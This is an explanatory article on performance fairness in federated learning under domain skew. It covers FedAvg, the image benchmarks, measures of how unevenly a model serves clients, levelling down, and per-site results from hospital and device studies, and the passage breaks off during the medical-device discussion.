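# Performance Fairness Across Clients Under Domain Skew in Federated Learning

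## Federated averaging, domain skew and the idea of performance fairness

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. The text people type on a phone would be good training data for a keyboard, but it includes passwords and private messages.

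All clients receive the same model, and it often works much better for some of them than for others. A frequent cause is that the clients' data look different because they come from different scanners, cameras or drawing styles. Performance fairness is the goal of having one shared model work about equally well for every client. Researchers try to explain the gaps and narrow them without making the model worse for everybody.

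### One round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. Training proceeds in communication rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current shared model, which is a long list of numbers w (the parameters). Each client then trains its copy by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its own examples, works out how the model's error on that batch would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and goes on to the next batch. After several passes over its data the client returns its model w_k. The difference between w_k and the model it received is the client update. The server averages the returned models, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round:

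w_new = Σ_k p_k w_k, where p_k = n_k / n.

Here n_k is the number of examples that client k holds, n is the total over all clients, and p_k is the client's aggregation weight. The weights sum to 1, so a client with a tenth of the examples has a tenth of the say. The procedure is meant to minimise

F(w) = Σ_k p_k F_k(w),

where F_k(w) is the average loss (a numerical measure of error) of model w on client k's examples. With p_k = n_k / n, F(w) is simply the average loss over all n examples, the same quantity that a company would minimise if it could pool the data. Some researchers instead give each of the M clients the same weight, 1/M.

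FedAvg and pooled training have the same objective but update the model differently. If every client took a single step on all its data, the weighted average of their models would exactly equal one step on the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps between averages, because communication with phones is slow and computation on them is fast. A client with 600 examples that makes 20 passes in batches of 50 takes 240 steps before it sends its model to the server. Taking many local steps cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the one-step baseline. It also breaks the exact equality, because each client's model can move toward parameters that suit its own data during those steps.

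Averaging the parameters of several good networks does not always produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two small classifiers of handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average performed poorly. When they started from the same parameters, as clients do in every FedAvg round, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier alone. However, both sets of images were random samples from one collection, and averaging is harder when clients have different-looking data.

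### Domain skew and label skew

Researchers usually describe how clients' data differ by factoring the distribution of client i's examples as P_i(x, y) = P_i(x|y) P_i(y), where x is the input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label, such as "car". P_i(y) is how often each label occurs at the client, and P_i(x|y) is what the inputs with a given label look like there.

Under label skew P_i(y) differs between clients while P_i(x|y) is the same. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, give the example of hospitals that specialise in different diseases and so hold different proportions of each diagnosis. Under domain skew the situation is reversed:

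P_i(x|y) ≠ P_j(x|y), while P_i(y) = P_j(y).

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parked cars in winter, which are covered in snow in some parts of the United States but not in others. Two clients may therefore hold the same number of car pictures, even though the pictures look quite different.

The terminology is not settled. Kairouz and colleagues class the snowy cars as "concept drift", while *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (2026) uses "feature skew" for the same thing. Kairouz and colleagues use "feature distribution skew" for a different condition, in which P(x) varies across clients but P(y|x), the rule that links inputs to labels, is the same for all of them.

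Real data probably mix several kinds of skew, and the clean definition of domain skew is an idealisation even in experiments. Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition in *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew* but note that the label proportions of their simulated clients can also differ. The amount of data per client usually differs as well.

If two clients attach different labels to the same input, as people do when they judge the sentiment of a sentence, no single model can be correct for both, and Kairouz and colleagues suggest that some personalisation may then be essential. Domain skew typically involves no such disagreement. A sketched giraffe and a photographed giraffe are both giraffes, so one model could in principle recognise both. When a shared model fails on the sketches, the cause must be the training procedure, the size of the network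 or the amount of data.

### What fairness means here

In *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) started from the observation that high average accuracy does not guarantee good accuracy on any individual device. They gave the definition of fairness that most later work follows, in which one trained model is fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across the clients. They do not require identical accuracy, which would make little sense when some clients' data are much harder than others'.

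Huang and colleagues define performance fairness as high average performance with an even spread, because a model that performs equally badly for every client would also have an even spread. In work on domain skew, several clients usually share a domain and researchers report one accuracy per domain, so a "neglected client" is in practice a client from a neglected domain.

Performance fairness is distinct from group fairness and contribution fairness. Group fairness concerns whether a model treats people of different sex, age or race equally well. Contribution fairness (also called "collaborative" or "collaboration" fairness) concerns whether clients are rewarded in proportion to what they contribute to training. It can conflict with performance fairness. For example, a small clinic that supplies few scans would earn little reward under contribution fairness, but under performance fairness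 the shared model should work as well there as at a large hospital.

A client that the shared model serves badly may make worse decisions. A hospital whose scanner produces unusual images, for example, gets less reliable predictions for its own patients, even if average accuracy across the federation is high. The client may also leave. Chen, Huang and Ye (2024), in *Fair Federated Learning under Domain Skew with Local Consistency and Domain Diversity*, argue that clients who feel undervalued lose the motivation to take part, which narrows the range of data the federation can learn from. Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness*, likewise expect distrust and lower participation. The argument is plausible, particularly since a dissatisfied client can always train a model alone. If the only client with a certain kind of scanner leaves, the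 next shared model will presumably be even worse for that scanner. But the experiments of Chen and colleagues don't test whether unfairness drives clients away, because they measure accuracy with a fixed set of simulated clients who cannot leave.

### The four benchmarks

Four image datasets recur in experiments on domain skew. Researchers use them to simulate a federation by giving each client images from only one domain.

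Digits combines four collections of the numerals 0 to 9. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and SYN contains computer-generated digits.

Office-Caltech has only 2,533 images, in ten categories of everyday objects. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes three of its four domains: Amazon has product pictures from the shopping site, while DSLR and Webcam have office pictures, from a high-quality and a low-quality camera respectively. The fourth, Caltech, comes from an older general collection of object photographs.

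PACS has 9,991 images in seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). Its four domains are photo (1,670 images), art painting (2,048), cartoon (2,344) and sketch (3,929). Li, Yang and colleagues built it for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) because they found the existing benchmarks too easy. Those benchmarks contained only photographs, and ordinary deep networks already handled much of the difference between cameras. Sketches are far more abstract than photographs, and the measured distance between domains in PACS was correspondingly larger.

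Peng and colleagues' DomainNet is much bigger, with about 0.6 million images in 345 categories and six domains. Federated studies tend to use small subsets of it. Wu and colleagues, for example, used ten categories and four domains (clipart, painting, real and sketch), with at most 200 images per category and domain, for a total of 7,914 images.

The simulated clients hold little data. The Office-Caltech experiment of Wu and colleagues has ten clients with 112 to 268 training images each. In *Domain-Skewed Federated Learning with Feature Decoupling and Calibration*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give each of their 20 Digits clients 1% of the images in its domain. Experimenters also choose how many clients each domain receives. Chen and colleagues divide 20 clients evenly over the domains, while Wang and colleagues draw an allocation at random and keep it fixed, which on Digits gives MNIST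 three clients and SVHN six.

Most of these experiments use ResNet-10, a ten-layer version of a standard image-recognition network that is very small by current standards. It converts each image into 512 numbers (its features), from which a final layer, the classifier, picks a label. Huang and colleagues instead use networks with 18 layers for Digits and 34 for Office-Caltech and PACS.

How well the results generalize depends on the choice of network. *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025) reports experiments in which CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions, supplied the features, and the clients jointly trained only a small network on top. Every method then scored so high on Office-Caltech and PACS that these benchmarks were no longer much of a challenge, though Digits still left room for improvement.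 The large gaps reported on Office-Caltech and PACS therefore mostly apply to small networks trained on little data, and a federation that starts from a strong pretrained model may see much smaller gaps.

### A good average and a failed domain

The table gives the test accuracy of plain FedAvg with ResNet-10, in per cent, as three groups measured it.

| Benchmark | Study | Accuracy by domain | Average |
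|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Chen and colleagues | MNIST 89.84, USPS 93.25, SVHN 79.54, SYN 41.35 | 76.00 |
| Digits | Wang and colleagues | MNIST 96.04, USPS 89.84, SVHN 88.04, SYN 51.05 | 81.24 |
| Office-Caltech | Chen and colleagues | Amazon 72.63, Caltech 58.57, DSLR 56.67, Webcam 45.52 | 58.35 |
| Office-Caltech | Wang and colleagues | Amazon 65.26, Caltech 59.82, DSLR 46.67, Webcam 51.72 | 55.86 |
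| Office-Caltech | Wu and colleagues | Amazon 79.79, Caltech 69.02, DSLR 44.67, Webcam 83.10 | 69.15 |
| PACS | Wang and colleagues | Photo 60.98, Art 52.49, Cartoon 74.63, Sketch 77.46 | 66.39 |
| PACS | Wu and colleagues | Photo 64.37, Art 49.85, Cartoon 69.40, Sketch 50.55 | 58.54 |
| DomainNet subset | Wu and colleagues | Clipart 66.52, Painting 59.99, Real 75.13, Sketch 50.98 | 63.16 |

In Chen and colleagues' runs on Digits, a model with an average accuracy of about 75% misclassifies more than half of the SYN images. Average accuracies are not comparable across studies because the studies distribute clients and images differently, and some also use different learning rates and numbers of rounds.

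The failed domain is not always simply the hardest one. SYN comes last in both studies, but on the other benchmarks the ranking of domains changes between studies. Webcam is the worst domain on Office-Caltech for Chen and colleagues and the best for Wu and colleagues. Sketch is the best domain on PACS for Wang and colleagues and nearly the worst for Wu and colleagues. The images in the failed domains also contained enough to learn from. When Wu and colleagues trained a separate network for each group of similar clients and joined the networks under one classifier, accuracy rose from 44.67 to 76.67 on DSLR and from 50.55 to 79.62 on PACS sketches, although this is not a like-for-like comparison because the combined model is about four times as large.

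The objective is part of the explanation, because F(w) is an average and contains no term for how the loss is spread across clients. Suppose four clients have equal weight. A model with losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 has an average loss of 0.5, and a model with a loss of 0.6 for every client has an average of 0.6. Minimising F selects the first model, which gives the fourth client more than twice the loss it would have under the second.

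This explains why FedAvg tolerates a failed domain, but not why a particular domain fails or why a different one fails when the experimenter changes the allocation of clients. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to aggregation weights that ignore how diverse the domains are and to client updates that overwrite one another when averaged. Wang and colleagues argue instead that each client's training confines the network's features to a narrow range that suits only that client's domain.

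## Measures of how unevenly a shared model serves its clients

Most studies of domain skew summarize a shared model by the mean and standard deviation of its accuracy across domains. A higher mean and a lower standard deviation count as better. However, a method can lower the standard deviation by making most clients worse off, or raise it while helping every client. Researchers have also borrowed measures of inequality from economics, computer networking and information theory.

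This section illustrates each measure with the same result from the Digits experiment of Chen and colleagues, in which FedAvg reached an accuracy of 89.84% on MNIST, 93.25% on USPS, 79.54% on SVHN and 41.35% on SYN. In the formulas, a_1 to a_n are the accuracies of n domains (or n clients) in per cent, and m is their mean.

### Averages over domains and over samples

The mean over domains is m = (1/n) Σ a_i, or 76.00 for the four numbers. It counts every domain equally, however many images each has. The mean over samples is Σ (s_i/s) a_i, where s_i is the number of test examples in domain i and s is the total. It equals the share of all test examples that the model gets right, so domains with more test examples count more.

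Weighting domains by size can change how large an improvement appears. On PACS, Wu and colleagues compared FedAvg with their own method, FKPL, which joins separately trained networks under one classifier. FKPL improved the unweighted mean over domains by 8.46 points. Weighting the domains by size raises the improvement to about 12.3 points, because Sketch, the largest domain, also gained the most.

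The same method can appear to raise accuracy when it is averaged over data points and lower it when it is averaged over clients. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays, with each of 31 speaking roles as a client. FedAvg predicted 51.1% of all characters correctly, but its mean accuracy over roles was 61.4%, so it did better on small roles than on large ones. Their fairness method, which gives more weight to clients with high loss, raised accuracy over all characters to 52.1% but lowered the mean over roles to 60.0%. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may be noise.

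### Variance and standard deviation

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Two versions are in use. Wu and colleagues divide the sum of squares by n − 1:

SD = √( Σ (a_i − m)² / (n − 1) ),

while Mukhtiar and colleagues, in their survey of fairness measures, divide by n. On Digits the four distances from the mean are 13.85, 17.26, 3.55 and −34.65 points, and their squares add up to 1,702. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 567 and a standard deviation of 23.82 points, the figure that Chen and colleagues print. Dividing by 4 gives 20.63. With only four domains, then, a change of formula lowers the reported unfairness by 13% while the model stays the same. With 20 clients the difference is under 3%.

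SYN alone accounts for 71% of the sum of squares, so the standard deviation in this example mostly measures how far one domain lags behind. A reader can't tell this from 23.82 alone, because four domains at 55, 55, 97 and 97 would have the same mean and a similar standard deviation, with two domains doing badly instead of one.

Another drawback of variance is that it depends on the unit. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination*, give the example of three people who receive 1, 3 and 5 dollars. The variance is 4 in dollars but 40,000 in pennies. Li and colleagues report variances in squared percentage points, so their value of 724 for one dataset corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points.

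### The worst and best served

Some measures use only the extremes. On Digits, the worst-domain accuracy is 41.35%, and the gap between the best and worst domains is 93.25 − 41.35 = 51.90 points. When there are many clients, one client's very high or low accuracy may be an accident of a small test set, so researchers often report the accuracy of the worst-served 10% and the best-served 10% of clients, which is two clients at each end if there are 20. A tenth of four domains is less than one domain, so in that case researchers report the worst domain instead.

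Accuracy for the worst and best tenths of clients shows which clients gained and which lost. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise vehicles from the readings of 23 roadside sensors, treating each sensor as a client. FedAvg averaged 87.3% accuracy, with 43.0% for the worst tenth and 95.7% for the best. Their fairness method raised the worst tenth to 69.9% and lowered the best tenth to 94.0%, while the average stayed about the same. The variance fell from 291 to 48, but only the accuracies of the worst and best tenths show that the improvement came almost entirely from the worst-served clients.

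The gap between the best-served and worst-served clients ignores all the clients in between. Jain and colleagues raise the same objection to the ratio of the smallest to the largest share, which is 1/5 both for shares of 1, 3 and 5 and for shares of 1, 4 and 5. Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness*, nevertheless prefer a ratio between large and small client losses, because guaranteeing a minimum performance can leave large differences above that minimum.

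### Measures that do not depend on the unit

*Angle to the all-ones vector.* One can treat the n accuracies as an arrow in n-dimensional space. If all accuracies are equal, the arrow points in the same direction as (1, 1, …, 1), and otherwise there is an angle θ between them:

cos θ = m / √( (1/n) Σ a_i² ).

The angle ranges from 0°, when all domains have equal accuracy, to arccos(1/√n), when only one of the n domains has an accuracy above zero. For four domains, this maximum is 60°. On Digits the cosine is 75.995/78.745 = 0.965, so the angle is 15.2°.

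*Jain's index.* Jain and colleagues designed this measure for computers that share a resource such as network capacity:

J = (Σ a_i)² / (n Σ a_i²).

Jain's index, J, is 1 when all shares are equal. If k of n users get equal shares and the others get nothing, it is k/n. For example, if ten people out of a hundred get two dollars each and the rest get nothing, J is 0.10. The lowest possible value is 1/n, or 0.25 for four domains, although Mukhtiar and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1. On Digits, J is 0.931.

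*KL divergence from uniform.* Li and colleagues divide each accuracy by the sum of all of them, which gives shares q_i that add up to 1, and then measure how far the shares are from equal:

KL = Σ q_i ln(n q_i).

The divergence is 0 when all domains have equal shares and at most ln n for n domains, which is 1.386 for four. The Digits shares are 0.296, 0.307, 0.262 and 0.136, which give a divergence of 0.041.

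*Gini coefficient.* Economists use this coefficient for inequality of wealth, and it rests on the differences between all pairs. Liu (2025), in *FedGA*, defines it for client accuracies as

G = Σ_i Σ_j |a_i − a_j| / ( 2(n − 1) Σ a_i ),

which runs from 0 to 1. *Fairis* (2026) has 2n in place of 2(n − 1), and with that version the maximum is only (n − 1)/n. The Digits accuracies differ by 27.67 points on average over the six pairs, and G is 0.182 by Liu's formula and 0.137 by the other.

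| Measure | Value at perfect equality | Worst value possible with four domains | FedAvg on Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (n − 1) | 0 | 57.7 | 23.82 |
| Standard deviation (n) | 0 | 50 | 20.63 |
| Best-to-worst gap | 0 | 100 | 51.90 |
| Angle to the all-ones vector | 0° | 60° | 15.2° |
| Jain's index | 1 | 0.25 | 0.931 |
| KL divergence from uniform | 0 | 1.386 | 0.041 |
| Gini coefficient, 2(n − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.182 |
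| Gini coefficient, 2n | 0 | 0.75 | 0.137 |

Several of these measures contain nearly the same information. Jain's index J is the square of cos θ, and both depend only on the ratio c of the standard deviation (computed with n, not n − 1, in the denominator) to the mean, since J = 1/(1 + c²). For moderate spreads, the KL divergence is roughly c²/2. A simultaneous improvement in the angle, the KL divergence and Jain's index is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

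The unit-free values also look reassuring for a model that misreads most SYN images, partly because accuracies are rarely close to zero. Jain and colleagues prove that if the largest share is K times the smallest, their index cannot fall below 4K/(K + 1)². On Digits K is 2.26, so the index would be at least 0.85 whatever the accuracies on the other two domains. The values also look reassuring because they are calculated from accuracies rather than error rates. Jain's index drops from 0.931 to 0.575 when applied to the error rates on Digits (10.16, 6.75, 20.46 and 58.65%), while the standard deviation is 23.82 either way. Mukhtiar and colleagues define the index in terms of each client's loss, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

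Unit-free measures have the advantage of taking some account of a falling mean. When Li and colleagues raised q, the strength of their fairness method, from 2 to 5 on synthetic data, the variance fell from 410 to 369, but the mean fell from 74.7% to 67.2% and the worst tenth from 32.2% to 30.0%. Judged by variance, the stronger setting was fairer. The angle, which is unit-free, rose from 15.6° to 16.3°, correctly indicating that the stronger setting was less fair, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

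### Levelling down

Levelling down means narrowing a gap by making the better-served worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, discuss it for demographic groups and object in particular to losses that do nothing for the worst-off. In cancer screening, for example, a system could become "fairer" by missing more cancers in the group it used to serve well. They trace this to measuring fairness only as a difference between groups, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default". Their argument also applies to clients, because the standard deviation across clients measures only difference.

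Wu and colleagues' results table lists FedAvg, FedHEAL and FedProto on Office-Caltech, and three methods on PACS. FedHEAL, by Chen and colleagues, discards inconsistent parameter changes and gives more weight to clients whose models move furthest in training. FedProto guides local training with class averages of the network's features.

| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy by domain | Mean | Standard deviation |
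|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Caltech | FedAvg | Caltech 69.02, Amazon 79.79, Webcam 83.10, DSLR 44.67 | 69.15 | 17.39 |
| Office-Caltech | FedHEAL | Caltech 63.75, Amazon 63.37, Webcam 68.62, DSLR 52.00 | 61.94 | 7.04 |
| Office-Caltech | FedProto | Caltech 69.11, Amazon 79.68, Webcam 84.48, DSLR 57.33 | 72.65 | 12.06 |
| PACS | FedAvg | Photo 64.37, Art 49.85, Cartoon 69.40, Sketch 50.55 | 58.54 | 9.85 |
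| PACS | FKPL | Photo 69.46, Art 45.83, Cartoon 73.08, Sketch 79.62 | 67.00 | 14.72 |
| PACS | FDSE | Photo 67.60, Art 51.47, Cartoon 80.30, Sketch 84.87 | 71.06 | 14.96 |

FedHEAL cut the standard deviation on Office-Caltech by more than half, but accuracy fell on three of the four domains, by 5.27 points on Caltech, 14.48 on Webcam and 16.42 on Amazon. The unit-free measures improved despite these losses, with Jain's index rising from 0.955 to 0.990, the angle falling from 12.3° to 5.6° and Liu's version of the Gini coefficient falling from 0.152 to 0.068.

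DSLR did gain 7.33 points, so the worst-served domain benefited and this is not levelling down in its purest form. The question is whether the other domains had to lose so much for DSLR to gain. FedProto suggests that they did not. It was more accurate than FedHEAL in all four domains, including DSLR. By standard deviation FedHEAL is still the fairer of the two, at 7.04 against 12.06, although no domain would be better off with it. (Chen and colleagues measured a higher mean for FedHEAL than for FedAvg on this benchmark, so the method does not always level down.)

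The DSLR gain is also less certain because the test set may contain only 30 images. Almost all the DSLR accuracies that Wu and colleagues report are multiples of two thirds of a point, as they would be if averaged over five runs on 30 images. If so, a gain of 7.33 points means about two more correct images per run.

Li and colleagues chose the q that reduced the variance most among those that kept average accuracy within 1% of FedAvg's. This safeguard rules out the kind of loss seen with FedHEAL here, but a few clients can still lose a lot of accuracy while the average holds steady.

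### Gains that widen the spread

On PACS, FKPL raised mean accuracy from FedAvg's 58.54 to 67.00, but it also raised the standard deviation across domains from 9.85 to 14.72. Sketch gained 29 points, Photo gained 5 and Cartoon gained 4, while Art, already the worst domain under FedAvg, lost 4. FKPL is therefore preferable if the priority is the average across domains, and FedAvg if the priority is the worst-served domain.

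FDSE, another method in the same comparison, has a standard deviation of 14.96, almost identical to FKPL's. However, it was more accurate than FedAvg in every domain, including Art, and the spread grew only because Sketch and Cartoon improved much more than the others. Its mean accuracy is also about 4 points higher than FKPL's, and its worst domain is almost 6 points more accurate. I would therefore use the standard deviation to describe the result, but not try to minimise it for its own sake.

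### What raw accuracy leaves out

An accuracy of 41% on SYN could mean that FedAvg neglected SYN, or that SYN is hard for any network of that size trained on so few images. The four accuracies cannot distinguish these explanations. One needs a baseline, and there are at least three candidates, all with the same network:

- Local-only training, in which each client trains on its own data. The gain from joining is g_k = (accuracy of the shared model for client k) − (accuracy of client k's own model). It can run from −100 to 100 points, and a negative value means that the client would do better alone.
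- Training on all the data from one domain. This indicates how hard the domain is once its clients no longer suffer from having little data each.
- Training on all the data from all domains. This separates the effect of averaging models from the effect of the objective, because FedAvg and pooled training have the same objective.

A simulation can run the last two baselines, but a real federation cannot, because its clients do not share data. Comparison with a baseline may reverse the impression that accuracy gives of which client the shared model serves better. Suppose that a SYN client reached 30% alone and an MNIST client reached 92%. The shared model would raise the SYN client's accuracy by 11 points, to 41%, and lower the MNIST client's by 2 points, to 90%.

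Domain averages can also hide differences between clients. Chen and colleagues have five clients in each domain and report one accuracy per domain. An average of 80% could come from five clients at 80%, or from four at 90% and one at 40%. Under ideal domain skew, clients within a domain have similar data, so their accuracies should be close, but they may not be when the clients' label proportions differ.

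Accuracy measured on each client separately is noisy because clients have small test sets. Li and colleagues ran one experiment in which 100 clients all drew their data from the same distribution. The variance of accuracy across clients was still 85, a standard deviation of 9 points, and the worst tenth of clients had 70.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the best tenth. Clients in their main synthetic dataset have 127 examples on average, a tenth of them for testing. With 13 test examples, a model that is right 89% of the time would show a standard deviation of almost 9 points by chance alone. Some of the spread in client-level results is therefore sampling noise rather than unfairness. The variance also depends on the number of clients. On the most heterogeneous synthetic data, it was 421 with 50 clients and 618 with 100.

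Wu and colleagues distinguish the spread across domains, which describes how unevenly one model performs, from the variation across repeated runs, which describes how much the result would change if the model were retrained with a different random seed. They average each domain's accuracy over five runs and calculate the standard deviation from those averages, which can understate unfairness. If one run gives two domains 90% and 50% and the next gives them 50% and 90%, both average 70% and the standard deviation is zero, even though each model had a 40-point gap between domains. It would be safer to calculate the spread within each run and then average. Chen and colleagues fix the random seed and average the last five rounds, which smooths out fluctuations late in training but does not show how much results vary between seeds.

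### Equal accuracy or equal gain

Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, argue that even performance is the wrong target when some clients' data are harder than others'. They propose to even out the loss gap

r_k = L_k(w) − L_k*,

where L_k(w) is the shared model's loss on client k's data and L_k* is the lowest loss that client k could reach with its own data. A negative gap means that the client gains from joining.

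They argue against requiring equal loss because the shared value could be no lower than the best loss achievable on the hardest client's data, even for clients with easy data. They illustrate this with three clients that each sort points in a plane into two classes. The classes are far apart for the first client, closer together for the second and almost completely overlapping for the third. For the distributions they use, the best possible classifiers would be right about 99.8%, 76% and 56% of the time. Since no training method can raise the third client's accuracy above about 56%, equal accuracy would require lowering the first client's to that level or below. In their experiment, two methods that favour clients with high loss harmed the first client.

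This objection is strong against exact equality but weaker against the aim of narrowing gaps that a better method could close. It also matters less when clients' best achievable losses are similar, because equal gaps and equal losses are then nearly equivalent.

Equal gain also has weaknesses, including that it does not prevent levelling down. Erraji and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, giving five clients different proportions of ambiguous images. FedAvg reached 88.9% accuracy, and every client did better than it would have alone. When the researchers strongly penalised unequal gains, the variance of the gains fell from 0.081 to 0.005, but accuracy fell to 81.8% and every client had a higher loss than its own local model. They acknowledge this and recommend tuning the strength of the penalty carefully.

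The baseline is also hard to estimate, because a client needs enough data to train a good model alone, and many clients in the domain-skew benchmarks have between one and three hundred images. A small clinic with few scans will have a poor local model and therefore a large apparent gain, so a method that evens out gains would favor better-equipped hospitals. And if the server gives more weight to clients with large gaps, each client has a reason to overstate how well it can do alone.

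The argument for equal accuracy is based on the people who depend on the model. If the model misses a patient's tumour, it doesn't help the patient that the hospital's own model would have missed it too. If a hospital's baseline is low because it has an old scanner or few patients, judging the shared model by its gain treats that disadvantage as a reason to expect less. Jain and colleagues' index can combine the two views because it applies to any quantity one thinks people should have equally. If some users are entitled to more, one first divides each user's share by their entitlement. For a shared model, a client's entitlement could be the accuracy that a network reaches when trained on all the data from that client's domain.

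I think the single-domain baseline is the better standard for judging how well a domain is served. Difficulty is a good reason to accept lower accuracy in a domain, but a lack of data is not, because the purpose of the federation is to make up for it. Local-only accuracy works better as a floor, since a client that does worse than this with the shared model has no reason to take part. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise recommend minimum acceptable rates for every group instead of equality between groups, and in medicine a minimum accuracy might matter more than any measure of spread.

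### What a study should report

No single measure is enough, but a fairly short set of numbers would let readers work out most of the others:

- The accuracy of every domain, with the number of test images behind it. If there are many clients, also the accuracy of the worst and best tenth of them.
- The mean over domains, and the mean over samples where domains differ in size.
- The standard deviation across domains, stating whether the formula divides by n or n − 1.
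- The change in each domain compared with FedAvg under the same conditions, including how many domains lost accuracy and by how much.
- The local-only accuracy of each client and the single-domain accuracy of each domain, with the same network.
- The variation of all these numbers over several runs, with different random seeds and different allocations of clients to domains.

The main result tables of Chen and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues give the accuracy on each domain and the mean and standard deviation across domains, which is enough to detect levelling down. They omit local-only accuracies and the variation between runs, so a reader cannot tell which clients would do better training alone, or whether a difference of two or three points would hold in another run.

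## Performance gaps between hospitals, devices and other real clients

In the image benchmarks, FedAvg's accuracy differs by roughly 20 to 50 percentage points between the best and worst domains, but the clients are simulated and hold little data. Studies with hospital records, medical devices and phones measure the gaps in practice and identify causes that the benchmarks mostly leave out, such as a decision cutoff that suits one client but not another.

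Most of the medical studies report the area under the ROC curve (AUC) rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient who died, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a fixed model, AUC does not depend on the cutoff above which a score counts as a positive prediction, or on how common positive cases are if the cases themselves look the same. So if one model has clearly different AUCs at two clients, the positive or negative cases must look different at those clients, because neither the cutoff nor label skew alone can cause the gap.

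### Cancer registries and intensive care units

Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues, in *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, used Danish and Norwegian registries to predict death within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. Their federated logistic regression had an AUC of 0.805 on Danish patients and 0.791 on Norwegian patients, a gap of only 0.014. A model trained on Norwegian data alone reached 0.802 in Norway, so the Norwegian registry might have done slightly better without the federation. On Norwegian patients, the uncertainty intervals of the federated model (0.763 to 0.816) and the Norwegian model (0.777 to 0.827) overlap widely. The overlap does not rule out a real difference, because both models were tested on the same patients, and an interval for the difference between their AUCs would probably be narrower than the separate intervals suggest.

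The federated model performed almost the same as the Danish one, which had an AUC of 0.806 in Denmark and 0.791 in Norway. Danish patients may dominate the shared model, since the narrower intervals for Denmark suggest a larger registry. If Norway's deficit of 0.011 is real, domain skew is the most likely cause, because the choice of cutoff cannot affect AUC, and different death rates would mainly shift the constant term of a logistic regression, which does not change how patients are ranked.

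In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026) used five intensive care databases from four countries to predict whether a reduction in the pressure that a ventilator keeps in a patient's lungs will last. A lasting reduction suggests that the patient may be ready to come off the machine. They trained a separate model on each database, one model by federated learning and one on the pooled records. The table gives the AUC of each model on each database's test patients.

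| Database | Patients | Episodes with a lasting reduction | Own model | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 3,347 | 35% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 3,494 | 46% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| UKA (Augsburg) | 1,783 | 40% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| HiRID (Bern) | 10,040 | 18% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| AUMC (Amsterdam) | 5,857 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

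Augsburg's federated score trails those of the other sites probably mostly because the outcome is hard to predict from its records, since Augsburg's own model reaches only 0.68 and the pooled model 0.67. Federated training itself lowers scores by 0.01 to 0.05 at every site.

The pooled model comes within 0.01 of the local model on all five databases, so one model can serve them all despite the skew. Much of the loss must therefore come from the federated procedure. The server combined the many small decision trees that the sites had grown rather than using FedAvg, so the result may not carry over to averaged neural networks.

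The difference between pooled and federated training is also smaller than it first appears. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.81 for the pooled model and 0.74 for the federated one, but the 0.81 is calculated on all test patients together and the 0.74 is an average over sites. Averaged over sites, the pooled model's AUC is 0.77, so the gap is 0.03.

The sites have both domain skew and label skew, and the study cannot separate their effects on AUC. Bern's monitors record vital signs automatically every two to five minutes, while other sites rely more on manual charting. The blood protein albumin is missing from 42% of records at one site and 99% at another. The share of positive episodes ranges from 18% to 46% across sites.

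Label skew and the cutoff probably matter more for the F1 score than for AUC. The F1 score combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of positive cases that the model finds). Sheikhalishahi and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5 at every site. In the eICU hospitals, the federated model's AUC was 0.04 lower than the local model's, while its F1 score was 0.12 lower (0.53 against 0.65). Bern and Amsterdam supply 83% of all episodes and have few positive ones, so the federated model may give scores that are too low for the eICU hospitals. The researchers gave positive cases extra weight during training to counter this, but it may not have been enough.

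### Medical devices, brain scans and phones

The cutoff seems to explain most of a much larger gap. Villegas-Ch (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, trained an anomaly detector on data from two collections of Internet-of-Things devices and from medical devices. The detector found 99.3% of the anomalies when trained on pooled data, but with FedAvg it found 53.0% overall and only 29.0% on medical devices.

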